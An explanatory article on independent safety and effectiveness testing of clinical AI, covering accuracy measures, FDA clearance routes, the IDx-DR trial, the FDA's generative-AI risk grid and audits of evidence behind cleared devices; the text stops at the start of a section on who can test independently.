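# Independent safety and effectiveness testing of clinical AI before deployment

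## Clinical AI and the terms used in testing it

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning (rules that a program derives from examples) to inform, direct or carry out the diagnosis, triage, treatment or monitoring of patients. Radiologists use it to mark suspected tumours on scans, ward staff use it to spot patients who may be getting worse, and some patients describe their symptoms to a chatbot. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Independent testing before deployment is the proposal that, before a clinical AI system is deployed, tests outside its developer's control should show that it works and does not cause unacceptable harm. A tester is independent if it neither built nor sells the system, and if its pay and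 right to publish do not depend on the result.

Suppose a company offers a hospital's emergency department a triage assistant, software that reads what a nurse types about each arriving patient and proposes how soon a doctor should see that patient. The company reports that it is 95% accurate. If 50 of every 1,000 arrivals need a doctor at once, a program that labels no one urgent is also right 95% of the time, but it misses all 50. So the hospital cannot tell from the figure whether the errors were missed emergencies or false alarms. It also does not know who decided what the right answers were, whether the company's engineers had seen the test cases while building the product, or whether the test patients came from a very different hospital. Nor can it tell how nurses will respond to the software's suggestions, whether the software will save lives, how bad its worst mistakes are, or whether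 the company tested the version it is selling.

The Epic Sepsis Model, used in American hospitals, produces a score that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an interview published by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, one speaker said hospitals' experience with the model shows that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients. Testers therefore need a statement of intended use before they measure performance. This statement specifies the task, users, patients and setting for which the maker offers the system.

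### Image readers, risk scores and language models

An image reader takes a scan, a photograph or a microscope slide and returns a mark, a label or a measurement, such as a box around a suspected nodule. Testers compare this output with a reference standard, the best available determination of the right answer, such as a biopsy result or an expert panel's verdict. Panels disagree and biopsies can miss disease, but each image has one recorded answer, so two testers using the same recorded answers will compute the same score.

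A risk score uses facts in the patient's record (age, diagnoses, laboratory results, blood pressure) to produce a probability or an alert, usually about something that has not happened yet. To test it, testers wait to see who falls ill, or check old records to see who did. Treatment can distort the results, because if a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, testers count the alert as a false alarm.

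Language-model systems take in free text or speech and produce text. Some draft visit notes, some answer doctors' questions about treatment, and some talk with patients directly. Many run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other companies build their own products. An answer file is not enough to score these systems, because two good replies to the same question may share few words, one reply may name the right disease and the wrong dose, and the same question may get a different reply tomorrow. Somebody has to read and grade the replies. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Mass General Brigham gave 21 general-purpose models 29 standardised cases, releasing each case in stages. Medical students scored the output at every stage against the MSD Manual, a medical reference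 work. The models often failed to work through the diagnosis. A score of this kind depends on the graders and their manual as well as on the model, so another team using another manual could get a different one.

A developer can also restrict a language model to a fixed set of outputs, such as five triage levels, and testers can then score its choice as they would an image reader's label. This scoring does not test anything else the product writes.

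The FDA took up these difficulties in August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*; "generative" covers systems that produce text or images. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, highlights open-ended inputs, variable outputs, the several subtasks that one product may perform, and the way a product changes as its maker alters the model, the prompts or the guardrails. A conversation can also begin with general information and become more directive with each turn, which a test of single replies would miss. A tool that advises patients on whether to seek urgent care can do harm by sending too many as well as by sending too few.

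### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Where an output is simply right or wrong, testers split accuracy into parts. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. Both start from the patient's true state, which a doctor looking at an alert does not know. The doctor wants the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really have the condition, and that depends on prevalence, meaning how common the condition is among the people tested:

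positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity might be tested on two groups of 10,000 patients, one in which 20% have the condition and one in which 1% do.

| Among 10,000 patients | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| With the condition, flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
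| With the condition, missed | 200 | 10 |
| Without the condition, flagged | 800 | 990 |
| Without the condition, not flagged | 7,200 | 8,910 |
| All flagged | 2,600 | 1,080 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 8% |

The software has the same overall accuracy, 90%, in both columns, but at 1% prevalence eleven of every twelve alerts are false. For half the alerts to be correct at that prevalence, with sensitivity unchanged, the developer would have to raise specificity to about 99.1%.

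A product with an 8% predictive value can still be useful. A clinic may gladly check twelve people to find one who is sick if the next step is a cheap blood test, but probably not if it is a biopsy or a night in intensive care. Even a correctly calculated predictive value can mislead a buyer, however. Developers often fill a test set with sick patients, because otherwise they would need a great many cases to find enough of them, and a predictive value computed on such a set will not hold in a screening clinic. Sensitivity and specificity vary less between settings, but they can still change. A clinic that screens healthy people sees earlier and fainter disease than a specialist hospital does, and a system may miss more of it.

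Most systems internally compute a score for each person and flag everyone above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more sick people but also causes more false alarms. Sensitivity therefore means very little without the specificity at the same cut-off.

### Four claims that one number cannot carry

High sensitivity and specificity, measured in suitable patients, support the claim that a clinical AI's output is accurate. The claims that clinicians use the output well, that patients do better, and that harms are rare enough to accept each need separate evidence, though people who argue about clinical AI often infer them from accuracy.

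Users can rely too much or too little on a clinical AI system. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where the user follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where the user fails to act because no prompt appeared. Urgency makes automation bias worse because the user has no time to weigh other information. Frequent false alarms can have the opposite effect. With the 8% system above, staff who have responded to eleven false alarms may respond slowly to the twelfth alarm.

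Accurate output may not help patients, even when the system's users are skilled. Finding a disease early helps only if earlier treatment works better, and some of what a sensitive system finds would never have harmed the patient. The medical journal JAMA convened a summit on AI in October 2024, and Angus (2025) led its report. Stanford Medicine (2025) quotes the report as finding that, for devices the FDA does regulate, "clearance does not necessarily require demonstration of improved clinical outcomes."

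Rare harm is the hardest of the four to establish with a small test. If a system makes a dangerous error once in 5,000 cases, about nine in ten tests of 500 cases will contain no example of it. An average improvement can also hide harm to a few patients or to one group of them. How rare a harm must be depends on its severity and on how often it happens in ordinary care without the software.

Published research focuses heavily on accuracy, particularly on tidy questions. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises a Stanford and Harvard review of more than 500 studies, of which nearly half used exam-style questions and 5% used real patient data. Brian Anderson heads the Coalition for Health AI, which brings together health systems and technology companies. He considers the lack of proof that tools work a bigger obstacle for the industry than policy, as Hughes (2026) reported in December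 in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*.

### What US device regulation leaves out

A good deal of clinical AI in the United States never comes before a regulator who could demand the missing evidence. When a device does, how much evidence the regulator demands depends on the approval route.

Some of it escapes by statute. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. The FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026, which replaced a version issued on 6 January, sets out how the agency reads the exclusion. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all of these conditions:

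1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, for example a diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
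4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them.

Software therefore remains a device if it analyses medical images for diagnosis or gives treatment recommendations to patients or their carers. A tool for urgent decisions also remains a device, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning.

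The FDA's regulation of risk scores has been disputed. Healthcare Dive reports that the agency's 2022 guidance brought software that predicts sepsis or stroke under its oversight, after scrutiny of a sepsis tool. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes complaints that the 2022 guidance imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, also criticized it, arguing in AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* that regulating tools as devices because of their analytical power or the range of data they use could keep them out of electronic health records, where they might do the most good.

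The FDA's 2026 guidance relaxes its position somewhat, though Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental. The FDA still considers that software offering a single recommendation fails the condition about supporting a professional's judgement. But where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. In the guidance's examples, a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test avoids FDA oversight, but the same program predicting an event within 24 hours is a device the agency will oversee. By the same reasoning, an alert for sepsis in the next few hours would still need oversight. A program can also propose a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings without oversight, but if it reads the image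 itself, it is a device.

None of the conditions depends on whether the software is right. The FDA recommends that makers describe their data and validation results so that a clinician can judge them, but the exclusion does not require an outside party to check the description. That leaves the checking to busy clinicians, who are subject to automation bias.

General-purpose chatbots fall outside FDA device regulation for a different reason. Whether a product counts as a device depends on the purpose for which a company offers it, and a general assistant is not sold as a diagnostic tool. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview, although nearly a quarter of language-model users in one survey said they had used a model for mental health. By September 2026 the agency had authorised no generative devices. Its August discussion paper is not even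 draft guidance, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that it does not settle which generative functions count as devices. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the paper drew hundreds of comments.

Tools that draft notes or summarise records also operate outside FDA oversight, as does software for scheduling and insurance approvals, according to Medical Economics (2025). Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by sticking to such administrative work until the rules become clearer. But AI-written summaries of visits can contain false statements or leave things out, as Penn LDI notes, and the next doctor may rely on them when treating the patient.

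The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) lists models that hospitals build for themselves among the tools that frequently fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction. The article also warns that the government has proposed dropping a disclosure requirement from the federal certification rules for health-record software. The requirement made developers disclose how they validate and update their predictive tools, whether or not the FDA regulated those tools. Yesil (2026), in a physician's short commentary titled *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, expects the looser rules to force health systems to build their own vetting processes.

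Meeting the legal definition of a device does not guarantee a federal test. Utah let Doctronic run a pilot in which AI handles prescriptions. Penn LDI wrote in April 2026 that this use fits the device definition in the FDA's guidance, but that the agency had not commented publicly. Utah and Doctronic say that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate.

### Gottlieb's proposal for hospital-built models

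In JAMA Health Forum in 2026, Gottlieb, now at the American Enterprise Institute, published a proposal for academic medical centres, the hospitals that combine patient care with teaching and research. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he wants Congress to create a specific framework for models that these centres develop and use, rather than apply the rules for commercial devices or leave the models unregulated. Three experts whom RAPS interviewed supported the plan. Gottlieb had already called for legislation in 2024, when he suggested something like the VALID Act, a bill on the regulation of laboratory tests, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *Journal Club* (2024). The two cases are closely parallel because hospital laboratories also develop tests for their own patients.

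Legal confusion is one reason to want such a law. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* says that nonbinding FDA guidance has left health systems unsure which tools are devices and hesitant to adopt unapproved ones. Research ethics boards have borrowed FDA standards for lack of a better standard. As a result, researchers and AI companies can face more scrutiny than a health-record vendor whose model does the same job. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic centres like hers already do a lot of internal scrutiny of AI tools. These centres also hold the records and see the patients, so they can test a model where it will be used.

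Robert Califf, another former FDA commissioner, is far less confident in hospitals. Stanford Medicine quotes his warning that no US health system can currently validate an AI algorithm once it is in use. Survey figures in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) are slightly more encouraging. Of the hospitals using AI, 61% had checked accuracy locally, though only 44% had used their own data to check for bias. According to the same article, nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds and may lack the staff for such work. This is a stronger objection to relying on hospitals in general than to Gottlieb's plan, which covers only the large teaching centres, but it would matter as soon as a centre passed its model on to a smaller hospital nearby.

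A separate category for in-house models would also need a boundary, which is becoming harder to draw because leading centres now enter long partnerships with companies. The centres supply patient data and a place to test, while the companies supply the models and computing power. The resulting products are both in-house and commercial, and lighter rules for in-house products would give companies a reason to present them that way. The harder objection is that a centre testing its own model has a stake in the result, even though it has good data and knows its patients well. Congress would have to decide whether the centre may test the model itself or must have someone else do it.

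## Evidence standards in medical-device approval

Since 1976, the standard in US device law has been that a medical device should come to market with "reasonable assurance" of its safety and effectiveness. People who want stricter testing of clinical AI tend to start from that standard, either adopting it or arguing that regulators apply it too leniently. The evidence needed to meet it varies widely. One product may need only a comparison with an older product on a few hundred stored scans, while another may need a trial in which clinic staff use it on patients.

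### Reasonable assurance and valid scientific evidence

FDA regulations define safety and effectiveness separately. There is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks if it is used as intended with adequate instructions and warnings. There is reasonable assurance that it is effective when such evidence shows that it will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population.

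Safety in this sense is a balance between benefit and harm, so a device that sometimes injures people can pass if it helps enough of them, and a nearly harmless device with no benefit should fail. The definitions set no minimum sensitivity or maximum rate of dangerous errors, so the FDA has to decide those for each product. For a diagnostic product, the agency can also treat a correct diagnosis as the clinically significant result, so evidence of accuracy alone can be enough.

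"Valid scientific evidence" includes well-controlled investigations, partially controlled studies, trials without a matched comparison group, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of substantial human experience with a device already on sale. Isolated case reports, unsupported opinions and reports too thin to evaluate do not count. Qualified experts must be able to conclude from the evidence, fairly and responsibly, that the device is safe and effective under its conditions of use. A company can meet this standard with a retrospective study, running finished software on stored scans with known diagnoses, even though the software has never influenced anyone's care. Under the regulations, well-controlled investigations are the preferred proof of effectiveness, but the FDA may accept other valid evidence. Congress has also told the agency to ask for the least burdensome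 evidence that will answer its question.

None of these standards requires an independent evaluator. The manufacturer normally designs the study, pays for it and sends the results to the FDA. FDA reviewers can question the analysis, ask for more data or refuse the application, but they do not usually test the product on their own cases.

### 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Manufacturers of all devices must follow general controls, which include registering the product, labelling it properly and reporting serious problems. Most devices in class I, the lowest-risk group, need no review before sale. For class II, the moderate-risk group, the agency usually adds special controls, which are requirements for a particular type of device, such as tests or a warning on the label. Class III holds devices for which these controls would not give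 enough assurance of safety and effectiveness, typically because the device sustains life or could cause serious injury.

Most AI devices take the route known as 510(k) clearance, after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It works by comparison:

1. The maker chooses a predicate, a device already legally on the market.
2. It shows that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate.
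3. It compares the technology of the two. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the differences raise no new kind of safety or effectiveness question, and must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.
4. If the FDA agrees, it declares the new device "substantially equivalent" and the maker may sell it.

The data can come from a clinical trial, but for software they often come from stored images or laboratory tests.

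A device with no suitable predicate automatically falls into class III, even if its risks are low. The De Novo route lets the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device ask the FDA to place it in class I or II instead. The maker proposes controls and presents evidence that those controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new category of device, along with any special controls. Other companies can then use the device as a predicate, so the decision shapes the evidence behind every later product in the category.

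Premarket approval is for devices that stay in class III. The manufacturer has to establish reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for the device itself, without relying on comparison to a predicate, and this nearly always requires clinical studies. The FDA also examines how the manufacturer makes the device, may consult a panel of outside experts, and can order further studies as a condition of approval.

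| Route | What the maker must show | AI devices cleared by July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | 668 |
| De Novo | That general or special controls give reasonable assurance for a new type of device | 20 |
| Premarket approval | Reasonable assurance for the device itself | 3 |

Fewer than one in 200 of these 691 devices went through premarket approval. If one of these devices is described as "FDA approved", it almost certainly came through 510(k), though someone who hears the phrase may assume it went through premarket approval.

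The FDA has also opened a pilot, called TEMPO, that temporarily exempts some companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use, MedTech Dive reports. One participant, Limbic, delivers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

### How a chain of predicates replaces new evidence

Suppose a company sells a program that measures lung nodules after a radiologist has outlined them. A competitor's program also draws the outline. The competitor claims the same intended use, measurement, and shows on 200 stored scans that its outlines agree with those of experts. A third company uses a neural network to draw the outline and compares its product with the competitor's on another 200 scans. A fourth extends the method to more types of scanner. At each step, the FDA asked the company to show that its product matched the one before. The software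 now does much more of the radiologist's work than the first product did, but no one has measured whether radiologists using it make better decisions.

Performance can also decline along the chain. Two products never score exactly alike, so a test of equivalence has to tolerate some loss, up to a limit called the non-inferiority margin. If the first product finds 92% of nodules and each successor may be up to three percentage points worse than its own predicate, the fourth successor could find 80% without any product having failed its test. Cleared products have not necessarily been getting worse, because makers generally want to advertise an improvement and FDA reviewers can object to a visible decline.

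About a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) trace back, through a chain of earlier products used for comparison, to devices without AI, so the evidence at the start of those chains concerned a different technology. The maker must still supply data where the new technology matters, but it can choose the comparison.

There is a good argument for clearing devices by comparison with earlier ones. If ten companies sell software that measures the same thing from the same scans, a tenth trial would take money and time and teach doctors little about a risk they already understand. The argument weakens as a new product differs more from the earlier one, and language models may differ a lot. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports that a product from the company UpDoc received 510(k)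 clearance in December 2025. Innolitics describes the product as conversational on the outside, with a fixed, rule-based protocol inside. That is consistent with the official count of no authorised generative devices only if the FDA regards the protocol as the device and the conversation as its interface. If so, a company may be able to bring a language model to market through a comparison that mostly concerns something other than the model.

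### The IDx-DR trial of 2018

A De Novo decision can also start a chain with much stronger evidence. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an Iowa company's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, which is damage from diabetes to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. The disease can cause blindness, and treatment works best before symptoms appear, so doctors advise people with diabetes to have regular eye examinations. IDx-DR was meant for screening in primary-care offices, where there is no eye specialist.

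IDx-DR was the first device that the FDA authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. A staff member photographed both of the patient's retinas and uploaded the images. If they were good enough, the software returned one of two results, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*: refer the patient to an eye-care professional because of more than mild retinopathy, or screen again in 12 months. Nobody in the office was likely to catch a missed case, so the software's accuracy mattered more than it would for a program that assists a specialist.

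*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reported the test behind the decision. The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary-care clinics. The camera operators had standardised training beforehand, so the trial tested the software together with the kind of user who would operate it in practice, and bad photographs counted as part of the system's performance.

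The reference standard used better images than the software did. Certified photographers took wide-angle stereoscopic pictures of each patient's eyes and cross-sectional scans of the retina. Graders at a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin scored them on an established severity scale. A patient counted as having the disease if either eye reached a set level on that scale or showed swelling at the centre of the retina. If the graders had seen only the software's photographs, they could have missed the same faint or peripheral damage as the software, and the trial would have recorded the software's result as correct.

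Before seeing any results, the investigators required IDx-DR to exceed 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. A company that chooses its pass mark after the trial can set it just below the product's score. It can also adjust the software's cut-off for a positive result to suit the test patients, trading some missed cases for false alarms until the results look good. Setting the targets beforehand, with the software frozen, prevented both.

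The investigators had complete results for 819 of the 900 people:

| Among 819 patients | Software positive | Software negative |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 |
| No more than mild retinopathy | 65 | 556 |

These counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The paper's main figures differ slightly (87.2% and 90.7%) because the investigators deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients and then corrected for this. The software produced a result for 96.1% of patients whose eyes the reading centre could assess.

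IDx-DR exceeded both targets, but by less for sensitivity than for specificity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. Its lower end was below the 85% target, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below the target. The interval for specificity, 88.3% to 92.7%, was entirely above its target. The 81 patients without complete results add further doubt, because eyes that are hard to photograph may also be harder to diagnose.

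About 73% of the positive results in the trial were correct, but that share depends on how common the disease is, and almost a quarter of the patients analyzed had it. In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, only about 51% of referrals would be correct with the published sensitivity and specificity. That may be acceptable when the next step is an eye examination. The trial had no comparison group receiving ordinary care, and it did not track whether patients kept their appointments or whether fewer of them lost their sight.

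It was also the company's own trial, and its lead author, Michael Abràmoff, founded IDx. The fixed targets and the outside reading centre limited the company's ability to influence the result, and any tester, independent or not, can use these protections.

### The special controls for later eye software

With the authorisation, the FDA created a class II category called "retinal diagnostic software device". BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* noted at the time that later products of the same type could use 510(k), with IDx-DR as their predicate. They would also have to meet its special controls. The regulation, which Innolitics reproduces, requires makers to:

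- describe the algorithm fully, analyse the hazards, and specify the cameras that the software needs;
- provide clinical performance data, including sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with confidence intervals, under the expected conditions of use;
- measure how much results vary between users and between cameras;
- supply a training programme and test whether it works on users;
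- define in a protocol how large a technical change would have to be to affect safety or effectiveness;
- put the clinical results on the label, along with a description of the patients and the clinics in which the testing took place.

AEYE Health obtained 510(k) clearance under these rules in 2022. Innolitics' *K221183 · Aeye Health, Inc. · PIB · Nov 10, 2022 · Ophthalmic* (2022) records that a human-factors study confirmed novices could operate the system. The clearance covers one camera model and adults not previously diagnosed with retinopathy. A new device in this category therefore needs more than similarity to an already cleared device.

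The controls specify what a maker must measure, but they set no passing score. The 85% and 82.5% targets applied to one trial and did not become law, so the FDA still has to decide whether a later product's score is good enough. The controls require much more than a comparison with a predicate, and a hospital can read the results on the label. But they do not require a prospective trial of 900 people, so a second product could meet them with a smaller or easier study than the first.

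### The FDA's risk grid for generative devices

IDx-DR tested for one disease and had two possible outputs, so its pass marks could be set in advance. A conversational system has no fixed list of outputs. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper presents the agency's early ideas about how to evaluate such systems.

The paper is not binding. The FDA states on its website that the paper does not propose a policy change or communicate what evidence the agency will expect in future applications. The agency also has not settled whether it already has the legal power to adopt the ideas or would need new powers from Congress. It took comments until 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it received more than 500, with a wide variety of advice. Formal rules may be a long way off. Covington cites the precedent of AI devices in general, for which the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019, an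 action plan in 2021 and its key guidance years later.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) centres on a grid for judging the risk of each function of a product, with risk rising along both axes. The first axis is how independently the function acts, and it has four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing someone to act, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second axis is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe.

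The FDA's examples show why it wanted two axes. A score that predicts a future cardiovascular event counts as non-directive information. Innolitics reports that advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain, or on how to change a dose of long-acting insulin, ranks high. All three products only give advice, but a patient who follows bad advice about chest pain may die at home. Risk can vary just as much among products that act without a doctor. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than treating a stroke with clot-dissolving drugs, which can cause fatal bleeding.

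A company cannot lower its product's place on the grid by rewording the output. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA sees directiveness as a continuum. Output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make it less directive. The FDA also suggests that a wrong answer may be more serious when the user is a patient, who often cannot check it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to any such presumption. The Chamber argues that a tool that gathers information for a future appointment is much less dangerous than one that tells the same patient to change a medicine today. The Chamber represents device makers and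 model developers, who would bear the cost of a higher rating, but its distinction is fair and the grid could accommodate it.

Lenz likens the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for medical-device risk management, in which risk depends on both the probability and the severity of harm. On this reading, greater autonomy makes harm more probable because fewer people can stop a mistake, which is true if the error rate stays the same. An autonomous system that is rarely wrong could still hurt fewer patients than an advisory system that is often wrong and whose hurried users accept its suggestions. The grid sorts functions before anyone has measured their error rates, so it can help decide how much testing a product needs but cannot replace that testing.

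### What the grid leaves undecided

The FDA suggests that the evidence could increase with a product's risk, from benchmark tests through clinical confirmation to monitoring after release, and that more monitoring might compensate for some uncertainty before release. Covington objects that the paper does not specify a level of scrutiny for any part of the grid. It is also unclear how the grid relates to classes I, II and III. The developer of a chatbot that advises people with chest pain can therefore tell that its product is high-risk, but not whether it needs a study of existing records or a randomised trial, or whether it can use the 510(k) pathway.

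The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says companies and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a product on either axis in the first place, so two companies could rate similar products differently. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples from different fields of medicine. It also warns that sudden jumps in FDA requirements would lead companies to design products to stay just inside a boundary instead of reducing the risk.

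The Chamber would use the grid to guide risk management and the amount of evidence required, but leave a device's class, predicate and regulatory route to existing law. The legal argument is sound. A device's class depends on whether general and special controls can give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and its access to 510(k) depends on whether a suitable predicate exists. Its position on the grid determines neither. But a high-risk conversational product could then qualify for 510(k) if it had a suitable predicate, and the demand for strong evidence would have to come from special controls or the reviewer.

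Covington reads the paper as a sign that the FDA does not intend to create a separate evidence standard for generative AI, which leaves reasonable assurance in place. Lenz finds that the paper does not explain how companies would apply that standard to a product whose outputs vary and which may change continually. Acceptance criteria, the scores a product must reach, should come from its design requirements, and the paper does not discuss how to write those requirements for such a product. The IDx-DR investigators could state their criteria as two percentages, but the maker of a chatbot would first have to decide which failures in a conversation count and how many of each it can accept.

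### Audits of the evidence behind cleared devices

Researchers have tried to find out what evidence companies have produced under these standards. Their totals seem to conflict because each group counted different things.

Lunde (2026) searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, and PubMed, the index of medical papers, for entries matching each of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 devices, or 2.5%, were linked to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and then follows them. Twelve had posted results. Three had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

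Windecker and colleagues reported a much larger figure in JAMA Network Open in 2025. Of 903 devices, 505 had a clinical performance study at the time of authorisation. These studies include retrospective ones on stored images, which companies seldom register as trials, so a search like Lunde's would miss most of the 505.

A similar review, based mainly on FDA summaries, examined the 691 devices in the table of routes above. The summaries gave no study design for 323 devices. Six reported data from randomised trials, three reported patient outcomes, and only 166 reported sensitivity. Where a summary stated the number of patients or cases, the median was 300. As the previous section showed, a test of that size will usually miss an error that occurs once in several thousand cases.

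In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles, including fairness, robustness and usability, and analysed 519 in detail. They found evidence of testing across several institutions, datasets or patient groups in 174 of the 519, and evidence of fairness, such as separate results for different groups of patients, in 130. The share of summaries with fairness evidence rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, but the share with evidence on how people use the device fell from 36.2% to 16.2%.

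Salih and colleagues report that 128 of 519 summaries, about a quarter, had no evidence on any principle. This understates the share because they had already excluded 586 summaries for containing nothing relevant. Including them raises the share to 714 of 1,105, or about 65%, and lowers the share with testing across several sites or datasets from 34% to 16%.

| Devices or summaries | Sources searched | Main finding |
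|---|---|---|
| 691 devices, to July 2023 | FDA summaries and databases, journal indexes | 6 with randomised-trial data; 3 with patient outcomes |
| 903 devices (Windecker and colleagues) | Evidence at the time of authorisation | 505 with a clinical performance study |
| 1,105 summaries, 2021 to 2025 (Salih and colleagues) | FDA summaries | 174 with testing across sites, datasets or groups |
| 1,357 devices, to December 2025 (Lunde) | FDA list, a radiology catalogue, trial registry, PubMed | 34 with registered prospective trials; 3 with patient outcomes |

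The figures should not be added together or read as a trend, because the groups overlap and the searches differ. The three devices with outcome data in one row may not be the same three as in another.

All of these searches can also miss existing evidence. For most 510(k) devices, the public document is a short summary written by the applicant, and the full submission stays confidential. FDA reviewers may have read a detailed study that the summary reduces to a sentence or leaves out. Salih and colleagues accept that a gap in a summary may mean that the company either did not do the work or did not report it. A registry search can miss a trial that a company registered under a product's earlier name, or one that a university ran without naming the product. Lunde's 34 and 3 are therefore minimum figures. But even if he had missed nine of every ten outcome studies, only about 30 devices, or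 roughly 2%, would have one.

For 218 of the 903 devices, Windecker and colleagues found an explicit statement that no clinical performance study had been done. For another 180, the documents did not make clear whether there had been one. Confidential evidence may justify the FDA's decision, but a hospital cannot use it to learn whether the test patients resembled its own, and an independent evaluator cannot check it.

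### Which devices need an outcome trial

Companies can reasonably reply to the figure of three in 1,357 that many of these devices should never need an outcome trial. The FDA's list includes many products that support a doctor's work only indirectly, such as hospital scanners that use AI to sharpen an image or correct for a patient's breathing. A company can test whether the images are clearer and the measurements are accurate, and counting deaths among scanned patients would add little.

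Outcome trials can also be impractically large. Suppose 2% of patients die under ordinary care and a tool would lower that to 1.8%. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 73,000 patients in each group. By the time the trial finished, the company might have replaced the software several times. If regulators demanded such a trial for every tool with a modest benefit, most would never be released, including those that save doctors time and harm no one.

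The reply is convincing for a scanner and for software that measures an organ. It is weaker for a program that decides which patients a doctor sees first, or that tells a patient to stay at home, because the program's benefit depends on what people do with its output. The reply also does not justify a lack of accuracy data for a diagnostic product, since a company can collect that data from a few hundred well-chosen cases.

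IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease, had no outcome trial and may not have needed one. Earlier trials had already shown that timely treatment of the disease prevents severe vision loss, so evidence that the software detected it in ordinary clinics supplied most of the remaining evidence needed. Earlier research provides less support for a sepsis alert. Antibiotics help people who have sepsis, but that does not establish that an alert leads doctors to give them sooner to the right patients, or that its false alarms do less harm than the delays it prevents.

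## Who can test independently, and on what conditions

People use "independent evaluation" to describe outside involvement ranging from checking a developer's paperwork to running its product. In the IDx-DR trial, for example, an outside reading centre graded images of the patients' eyes, but no outsider tested the software on patients the company had not enrolled.

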